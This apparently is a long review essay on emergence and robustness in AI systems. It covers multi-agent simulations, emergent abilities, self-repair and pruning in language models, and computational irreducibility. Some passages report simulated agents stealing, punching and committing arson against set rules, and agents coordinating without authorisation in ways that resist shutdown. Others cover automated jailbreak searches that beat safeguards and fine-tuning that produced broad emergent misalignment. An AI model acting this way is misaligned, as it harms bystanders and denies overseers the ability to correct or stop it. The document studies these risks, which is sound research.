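A minority of committed agents, which never change their choice, can overturn a settled consensus. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that as groups grow, the share of committed agents needed to do this approaches a fixed value. A larger group can therefore withstand more committed agents, but not a larger share of them. This is a disadvantage if a single flaw or attacker can affect the same share of agents in a group of any size.

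When agents work separately, their errors are closer to independent, so voting can remove many of them, but the agents do not form a self-organised group. Letting them influence each other may produce a stable group, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

### SwarmWorld

Agents can also coordinate through what they build. SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts 200 identical agents with no assigned roles on a map of 72 by 54 squares. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the map contains raw materials such as chitin, cellulose and algae, and has periodic droughts, storms and pollution. The agents have to build and program devices that help the environment withstand these events.

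The researchers compared four versions:

- **Full culture:** the agents could talk, teach, trade and change one another's programs.
- **No communication:** they could not exchange messages, but could still inspect and copy the devices that others had left behind.
- **No explicit culture:** they could not communicate or inherit programs either, and could observe only physical changes, such as a new device or a shrinking supply of material.
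- **Isolated search:** 100 agents each worked alone in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

In Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), devices served much the same purpose as an ant's scent trail. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. The agents also specialised without instructions as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and moved between these roles as the technology developed.

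The researchers then removed all the agents, so nobody could repair the devices, and exposed the devices to further disasters. They scored how well all the devices together kept providing their services. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, 25 per cent higher than the 0.0356 for isolated search. These agents could not talk, so conversation cannot explain their advantage. Envisioning reports that isolated search remained competitive at producing the single best device, and that explicit culture increased collaboration but did not always improve the results.

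The test is unusually clear because the simulated world, not the agents, determined whether the devices worked. However, it measured the robustness of the collection of devices, not of the group that built them. The 200 agents may also have built more devices than a single agent, which would raise a score based on the devices' total service. Downes (2026) quotes the paper's modest conclusion, "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which applies when a task depends on building and maintaining many things that work together.

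In John (2026), *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, earn or lose money according to their contributions, and gradually specialise. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an experiment in which agents also specialised, but became more organised without becoming more capable. Fifty agents had three hours to build a civilisation in the game Minecraft, but abandoned many of their plans after zombies attacked on the first night. Four of them later spent 11 minutes appointing someone to be solely responsible for fertilising one block of wheat with one piece of bone meal.

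### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that sells agent systems, tested how groups of agents behave over a longer period. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town had a mixture of the four models. The agents had more than 120 tools, including some for voting on new rules and others for punching, stealing and arson, which the rules explicitly prohibited. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

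| Model | Survivors | Punches, thefts and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily for 15 days | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose rapidly until all had died | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most votes, often divided |

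*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Grok town lasted less than four days, during which its agents committed about 180 crimes. In the other towns, order and survival did not always go together. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town broke few rules but did not coordinate, and all of them died. The Gemini town kept its whole population despite constant crime. The Claude town was peaceful, but Akkil and colleagues interpret its approval rates above 85 per cent as a sign that voters passed proposals with little scrutiny.

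Agents that had kept the rules when living with copies of themselves broke some rules in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it, so companies should test whole systems as well as single models. The result also weakens the idea that well-behaved agents will form a well-behaved group. However, seven of the ten agents in the mixed town died, so scarcity or fear of attack, rather than the bad influence of other agents, could have changed the survivors' behaviour. The deaths may also help explain why crime levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could be a sign of restraint.

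These results need particular caution because the company ran each version only "several times" and reports one representative run of each. It says the general outcome was the same each time while the numbers varied, but these are too few runs to estimate how often a town would collapse. It also tested only one mixture of models. A better test would vary the mixture over many runs and keep the energy supply the same, so that agents would have different neighbours but equal chances of survival.

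### Robust for whom?

Collective organisation made some of these systems more robust. In MAKER, the user received a correct solution even though individual agents made mistakes. In SwarmWorld, a shared map improved the services that remained after the agents had gone. In both cases, the experimenters had specified what should survive and measured it independently of what the agents agreed on.

Consensus mainly preserves whatever the majority already prefers. It helps a group keep following a good rule when one member malfunctions, but it also makes a bad rule harder to fix, because the group will treat a corrected agent as it would a faulty one. An operator who discovers that a rule is bad may have to correct many agents at once or stop the whole group.

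People outside the group have even less protection. Agents have also coordinated without authorisation outside such simulations. The evaluation organisation METR reported this in August 2026, and *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an episode on a third-party wiki. If agents cooperate on an unwanted task, their ability to replace failed members and share solutions makes them harder to stop. The fourth premise concerns the disturbances that AI systems should withstand, but some disturbances need to succeed, including people's attempts to correct the system or shut it down.

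## Emergent abilities, self-repair and brittleness in large trained models

The agents in these groups run on language models, which are themselves systems of many interacting parts. Training adjusts billions of weights, and nobody decides what most of them do. Some researchers have therefore asked whether large models show emergence, and others have tested how well they withstand damage.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

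"Emergence" has three common meanings when applied to language models. It can mean that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger, that a model has an ability nobody explicitly trained it to have, or that the network has developed a simpler internal organisation that explains its behaviour. These can occur separately. For example, a model might learn to translate without specific training, but its translation might improve only gradually with model size.

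Internal organisation is the only sense of emergence that matches the term's meaning in physics, and the only one that gives a reason to expect robustness. If a few large-scale variables determine what a model does, damage to individual weights should usually make little difference.

### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the first meaning. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion 80 per cent.

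On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested trying a different architecture. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major changes to the architecture.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each right independently with probability q. A test that accepts only perfect answers then gives a score of q¹⁰. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point with a score of the form xⁿ.

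| Probability that a token is right (q) | Average number of correct tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

If a model has an independent probability q of getting each token right, its chance of getting a whole ten-token answer right is q^10. As q rises from 0.8 to 0.95, this exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60, although the model gets only 1.5 more tokens right on average. At q = 0.5, a test with 100 questions would show no perfect answers about nine times in ten, so a weak ability can look like no ability. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size when they gave partial credit. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance.

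Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. They thought this only partly explained the jumps in performance, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option. Berti and colleagues add that partial credit can be misleading. For example, a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets three of the four digits right but is wrong by 7,000.

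*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some jumps in performance remained under continuous measures, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a threshold, after which performance improved. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes.

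A 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, may partly reconcile the two sides. For each size, the researchers trained at least 200 small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size, but someone who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

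Scoring therefore explains some jumps but probably not all. The second meaning of emergence is also disputed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. Without such examples, the models they tested did little better than chance on 20 of 22 tasks. Those models are old, and newer ones do far better on many reasoning tests.

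### Looking for emergence inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues argue that test scores cannot settle the question, however suddenly they rise. An ordinary computer program may also fail until a programmer adds the last missing loop, and nobody would call its sudden success emergent. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
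2. **Criticality:** the system reorganises rapidly as some quantity changes, as a magnet does at its critical temperature.
3. **Compression:** the system forms a compact internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small set of building blocks, like an alphabet, with which it can represent many different things.
5. **Generalisation:** abilities learned on one task help with different ones.

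They conclude that the evidence for language models is suggestive but incomplete. One of their examples is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which could be a case of compression. But another study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model relied on it to predict legal moves.

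Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas. A calculator is more capable than people at arithmetic but lacks this kind of intelligence. They think language models have at best shown emergent capability.

Berti and colleagues largely accept this standard and reply with newer evidence. In 2025 Yang and colleagues studied how models use attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Heads in the early layers turned tokens into abstract symbols, others continued the pattern of symbols, and later ones turned the result back into a token. A simple decoder could read the symbols from the network with more than 98 per cent accuracy, even for tokens it had not encountered before. The same organisation appeared in three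 families of models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, but four older GPT-2 models lacked a robust version of the first stage.

Finding a compact mechanism inside a network is much better evidence of emergence than a test score, but researchers have done this for only a few tasks. They have yet to look for such mechanisms behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. A compact mechanism may not be robust, because it may depend on a few essential components. Researchers test its robustness by damaging the network.

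### Self-repair

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part collects information from other tokens and a feed-forward part processes the result. Both parts add their output to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each part contributes directly to each score.

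In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled one attention or feed-forward layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced for other prompts. The predicted token's score should have fallen by at least the layer's direct contribution, but it usually fell by less. When an attention layer was disabled, a later one sometimes contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less.

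In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If an attention layer there contributed 2 points, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6. The developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, so training had not prepared the model for missing layers. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components and so favours networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

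*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined smaller components and found that many attention heads in the later layers of another model, Pythia-1B, had partial backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in one task on GPT-2 Small. These heads normally suppress a word that other heads promote. When the researchers disabled the promoting heads, the two heads had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression offset part of the loss.

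Backups also seem to be specific to the heads that are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared removing three important heads with removing other sets of three that did similar damage. Only the loss of the original three reliably revealed their backups, so a general response to damage cannot explain the effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the model does not respond to damage at all. They had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then changed the signal from these neurons by degrees. At λ = 1 it was normal, at λ = 0 it favoured neither answer, and at λ = −1 it favoured the wrong one. The contribution E of a later component to the verdict was approximately

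E = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution when the signal is neutral and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose that own = 1 and γ = −3. The component normally contributes −2, which opposes the correct verdict, but at λ = 0 it contributes +1. A researcher who only compares the intact model with the damaged one would see the component apparently come to the rescue. In fact, it follows the same straight line throughout. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

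If this is right, self-repair happens without anything detecting an error, so it is not self-correction. Suppose a later component always cancels 70 per cent of an earlier signal. Removing the signal also removes the cancellation, so the output falls by only 30 per cent of the signal's size. The model loses little because it was gaining little from the intact signal. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied a single true-or-false task with a one-word answer, so other cases of self-repair may work differently.

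### Missing layers and critical weights

Whole layers can also be dispensable. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original next-token accuracy without retraining, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping did less harm than deletion, and models with more layers were more robust.

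Lad and colleagues suspect that the running total explains this tolerance. Information can skip a layer and still reach the output, so the network may behave like many shallower networks whose predictions of the next token are combined. However, tolerating a swap does not prove that two layers do the same job. *No Free Swap* (2026) found that two tests of whether layers are equivalent, exchanging them and replacing one with a copy of the other, can produce different results.

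The accuracy figures are also per token. If a damaged model had a 95 per cent chance of matching the original on each token, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 100-token passage exactly only 0.6 per cent of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless, but one wrong number can ruin a calculation.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and tested them on tasks that require long reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test declined slowly as layers were removed, but its score on competition mathematics, which can take thousands of tokens, was close to zero once 10 per cent of the layers were gone. s1.1-7B performed much worse after losing just one layer. The damaged models often repeated the same steps, and giving them more time to reason no longer helped much.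 Retraining on 10,000 examples did not restore the lost ability.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also found that removing a single layer can sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) confirms that models with parts removed often fail at generating text but still do well on other tasks.

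Changing a single weight can sometimes disable a model. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one weight by four made LLaMA2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, produce nonsense. Changing some other weights of the same type had no noticeable effect. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), researchers set a few critical weights to zero in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's score on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so anyone relying on that test alone would have missed most of the damage.

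Random faults would rarely cause this kind of failure. If they hit one weight in a million, a model with 13 billion parameters would have about 13,000 faulty weights, but any particular weight would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of being hit. Someone who knows which weight matters needs to change only that one. Language models therefore resemble the unevenly connected networks that Albert and colleagues studied.

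Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues in which performance declined gradually as parts of a model were removed, then collapsed at a critical point. For methods that remove individual weights, this point came at 55 to 65 per cent removal. The critical point resembles an error threshold, but these methods usually remove the least important weights, so the figure does not apply to random faults.

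### Damaged and hostile inputs

Language models can also cope with damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences, then altered some of the numbers in the input. The models often still predicted the correct next number, although they had been trained only on undamaged sequences. Five larger language models also answered many questions correctly after the researchers deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

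Further training on moderately damaged sequences made one small model much more robust. Its accuracy had fallen to 50 per cent when 40 per cent of the numbers were altered, but after the training it fell that far only when 90 per cent were altered. The training caused no measurable loss of accuracy on undamaged input. In the language models, activity in the first layer partly predicted failure. Flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of inputs caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging inputs at random.

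Adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the model, are harder to withstand than this kind of damage. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained why in 2014. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If noise moves every input up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way. The total then shifts by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, a hundred times as much, even though each change is the same size as before.

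Automated searches can find harmful inputs to language models, even though these models are not simple sums and an attacker has to change words instead of adjusting numbers slightly. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used such a search to find text that made models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. Text found with openly available models often worked on closed commercial ones too, which suggests that these models share weaknesses as well as mistakes.

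Evidence from 2025 indicates that the problem persisted in much more capable models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences. The developers of most had reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But some safeguards had improved considerably. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to get around the safeguards of one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

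Evidence from large language models does not support the fourth premise's step from accidental disturbances to hostile ones. Their tolerance of missing layers and misspelled words was unplanned, so unplanned organisation can provide some robustness to accidental damage. However, the models do not have comparable resistance to inputs chosen to cause failure. Language models are trained centrally, so they are not a direct test of self-organising designs, but the claim that such designs resist attack still needs separate evidence.

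### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behaviour far more broadly than its developers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

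Another model, trained on flawed code that users had explicitly requested for a computer security class, did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The effect seems to have depended on the implied intention to deceive the user.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation later that year. They found a pattern of activity in the network that was associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened this pattern. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. It was apparently easier for training to change the general character of the answers than to instil one narrow bad habit. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

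Berti and colleagues note that even slight contamination of the training data can cause broad misalignment. Unlike a missing layer or a hostile prompt, contamination changes the weights themselves, and its effects last until somebody retrains the model.

The OpenAI finding is also relevant to the hope that a simpler internal organisation would make models robust. A single large-scale variable seems to influence many kinds of behaviour. Small errors in individual weights may hardly affect such a variable, but training that shifts it can change all of those behaviours. Developers can use the same variable to detect and correct the problem if they know where to find it in the model.

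## When emergent behaviour can be predicted without running the system

A developer who knows the few large-scale variables that determine a system's behaviour can predict that behaviour without following every part. The argument's fifth premise, that people can establish whether a self-organising system is robust, is much easier to defend if such variables usually exist. Some researchers doubt that they do, and think the only way to learn what a complex system will do is to run it.

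### Weak and strong emergence

In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad held that nobody could deduce certain properties of a whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* considers his account the most developed version of an older view. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level.

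Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulating the system. The work then grows in proportion to how far ahead the prediction reaches. Bedau means this as a fact about the system, because even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous computing speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what people can derive describes only their knowledge. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses the terms differently, calling emergence weak if it is compatible with everything being physical and strong if it is not.

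John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, shows how a property can follow from the rules and still be surprising. Each cell in a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. This is what happens to a pattern of five living cells called a glider:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
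. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

A glider in Conway's Game of Life reappears in the same shape every four steps, one cell further down and one to the right. The rule contains nothing about movement, and no cell moves. Because the cycle repeats, an undisturbed glider will travel exactly a million cells diagonally in four million steps. This can be calculated without simulating those steps, so the glider's long-term path is surprising but not weakly emergent.

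No one knows a shortcut for predicting the behaviour of the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern. It grows irregularly, throws out gliders and settles down after 1,103 steps in an area of 51 by 109 cells. People discovered this by running the pattern, and Bedau counts its limited growth as weakly emergent.

Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic". He also found that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, which were generally about 25 years old. Engineers can ignore strong emergence when predicting what an AI system will do because, barring hardware faults, a digital computer's next state follows from its current state, program and inputs, including any random numbers. Weak emergence is the practical problem, because a program's behaviour can follow from its instructions without anyone being able to foresee it.

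### The argument from irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no substantially faster way to find its future state than to run it. Predicting such a system a million steps ahead takes about as much work as a million steps of simulation. A pessimistic argument about AI starts from this idea:

1. Some systems have no shortcut to their future.
2. Learned and self-organising systems may be among them.
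3. People can therefore find out how these systems behave only by running them.

If this is correct, developers have to rely on testing, and they cannot test every situation. Gershenson doubts the fifth premise for a similar reason.

Wolfram based the claim about missing shortcuts largely on experiments with cellular automata. Some automata settle into a steady state or a repeating or nested pattern. Others look random or produce structures that move and interact, and he hypothesised that most of these are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that his definition is somewhat loose, since it is not always clear how to compare how much work different computers do. They therefore treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, which has an exact meaning.

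Irreducibility may also apply to some learned systems. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent neural networks can simulate any computer if their values have unlimited precision. But a network that passes each input once through a fixed number of layers finishes after a known amount of computation, so the difficulty in predicting its behaviour comes from the number of possible inputs rather than the length of the run. Irreducibility is a greater concern for neural cellular automata and AI agents, because their earlier states or actions affect everything that follows.

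### Undecidable questions

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this for the question of whether a computer program will ever stop. Conway later showed that the Game of Life can simulate any computer. Patterns that keep producing gliders and patterns that destroy them can together act as logic gates, with gliders as signals. An algorithm that could determine for every starting pattern whether its activity will ever settle down could also answer Turing's question, so no such algorithm can exist.

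Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute, such as returning zero for every input. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Kari (1994), in *Rice Theorem for the Limit-Sets of Cellular-Automata*, proved a counterpart for the long-run behaviour of cellular automata, even those with only a single row of cells. An automaton's limit set contains every configuration that can still appear no matter how many steps have passed. Kari's theorem states that all nontrivial properties of limit sets are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine for every update rule whether a particular unwanted pattern will eventually become impossible.

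Kari's proof allowed cells to have any number of states. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (Guillon and Richard, 2010) proved that the result also holds for a row of two-state cells, except that an algorithm can determine whether the limit set contains every configuration. In two or more dimensions, that question is also undecidable.

Strange starting states are only one cause of the difficulty. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (Delacourt, 2021) proves a similar theorem for a version of the limit set designed to leave out atypical behaviour. *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (Di Lena and Margara, 2009) examines how an automaton changes configurations within its limit set. No equally general theorem is possible for these changes, but many individual questions are still undecidable, including whether the automaton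 leaves all of these configurations unchanged.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every automaton, but particular automata can be easy to analyse. In Wolfram's rule 128, each cell in a row is black or white and becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Every white gap between two black stretches widens by two cells per step. After t steps, it is at least 2t + 1 cells wide, so a gap of any given width eventually stops appearing. The limit set therefore consists of exactly those rows with at most one unbroken black stretch. Toom's proof that his rule can preserve a bit despite noise is a much harder example of such an analysis.

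Designers can also choose systems that they know how to analyse, just as programmers can write programs that provably stop. The theorems assume an infinite grid or unlimited time, whereas a closed, deterministic system with finite memory must eventually repeat a state. An algorithm could in principle determine such a system's long-term behaviour by following it until it repeats, but there are usually too many possible states for this to be practical.

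### Predicting only the large scale

The argument from irreducibility is an inference from a claim about a system's exact future to a claim about its general behaviour. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this inference by looking for coarse-grained descriptions of the 256 simplest automata. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells, and each cell responds only to itself and its two immediate neighbours.

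One of these automata, rule 146, produces a complicated pattern that looks random. A cell's next colour depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, it becomes black if they are 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of three cells, so that each block has one of eight patterns.
2. For each of the 8³ = 512 arrangements of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for three steps and record the new pattern in the middle block.
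3. Choose a coarser description. For rule 146, a block counts as black if all three of its cells are black, and as white otherwise.
4. Check that any two arrangements with the same coarse description also lead to the same coarse result. If they do not, try another description or block size.

Rule 146 passes the check, and its blocks follow rule 128. This is easy to prove by hand. Suppose three adjacent cells all become black. If the left cell had the neighbourhood 001, the middle cell's neighbourhood would start with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 produces black. If the left cell had 100, the middle cell would need 001, and the right cell's neighbourhood would then start with 01. The left cell must therefore have had 111, and so must the other two, so all five cells involved were black. Going back two more steps in the same way shows that a block can be all black after three steps only if it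 and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start.

We can therefore predict what happens to large black areas without running rule 146. A black stretch of 300 cells with white at both ends loses one cell at each end per step, so 100 of its cells remain after 100 steps, whatever lies beyond those white cells. Changing a white block from one mixed pattern to another can create differences that spread without limit in the detailed picture, but the coarse picture stays the same.

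Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 automata, including some that look random. They found none for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or their mirror images and colour reversals, but suspect that more computing power would help. A block of four cells has 16 possible patterns, and there are 65,534 ways to label those patterns black or white using both labels. For blocks of five cells, there are more than four billion ways.

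However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, which can simulate any computer, was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be undecidable. They found a predictable description of it, but it was trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so a description that records only whether each block has this pattern becomes white everywhere after one step and stays that way.

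A 14-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik can also simulate any computer. Its designers left part of the rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they found a coarse-grained version with four states in which nothing ever changes. This version captures three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. People can therefore predict some large-scale features exactly despite undecidability, so the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. Whether those features include the ones that matter depends on the system.

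### Causal emergence

Trying every coarse-grained description is impossible for most systems, so researchers have looked for measures that identify the useful ones. In 2013 Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced causal emergence, in which a higher-level description has stronger relationships between cause and effect than the detailed one. Suppose a system has four states and changes according to these probabilities:

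| Current state | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we combine A, B and C into one state, X, all the randomness disappears, because X always leads to X and D to D. The original theory measures this improvement by effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often, and the measure is

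EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy, which has a different meaning here than in biology, is 0 if all states are equally common as successors and 1 if every state leads to the same one. In the four-state description, determinism is 0.21 for A, B and C and 1 for D, for an average of 0.41. Degeneracy is 0, so EI is about 0.81 bits. With two states, determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and EI is 1 bit. Grouping the states therefore increases EI by 0.19 bits.

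In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues that this measure misses some cases. Suppose instead that A and B each lead to A or B with equal probability, and C and D each lead to C or D. Grouping the states into two pairs again removes all the randomness, but EI stays the same. His revised theory drops the factor log₂ n and adds up the gains along successively coarser descriptions, so several levels can contribute.

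| System | EI, four states | EI, two groups | Revised measure, four states | Revised measure, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C mix, D stays | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| A and B mix, C and D mix | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Critics object that the original results depend on setting every state equally often. In the first system, this gives A, B and C a combined weight of three quarters in the four-state description, while X has a weight of only one half in the two-state description. If X keeps the weight of three quarters, EI is 0.81 bits for both descriptions and the causal emergence disappears.

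Hoel replies that scientists must be able to treat each level independently. Nobody studying a light switch would weight its positions by the number of atoms involved. He adds that the revised theory can find gains even when the weights at both levels come from how often the states occur. If X has a weight of three quarters in the example, the revised measure still rises from 0.41, but to 0.81 instead of 1. The result is less fragile than before, but its size still depends on the chosen weights. The gain also comes from dividing the same 0.81 bits by log₂ 2 instead of log₂ 4, so a sceptic could say that the coarser description contains no additional information about the future.

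*Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues applied the original measure to protein interactions in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But the original theory requires a way of grouping the states in advance, and the number of possible groupings grows rapidly with the number of states, from 4,140 for eight states to more than 50 trillion for twenty.

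Prediction does not require either measure. The two-state description of the first system is exact, however often each state occurs, because A, B and C all have the same probability of leading to D, namely zero. Hoel also checks that his coarser descriptions are consistent with the detailed dynamics. This consistency matters more than the score for reliable prediction, but he treats it only as a condition for a valid description, not as evidence of causal emergence.

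### Software in natural systems

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) focus on whether a higher level of a system is self-sufficient, and they compare such a level to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the exact state of the electrons in the transistors, so a programmer can predict c without knowing that state.

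A level of a system can be self-sufficient in three ways. It has informational closure if its own history predicts its future as well as the full microscopic history would. It has causal closure if setting its large-scale variables is enough to guarantee particular large-scale outcomes. It has computational closure if its computations are self-contained.

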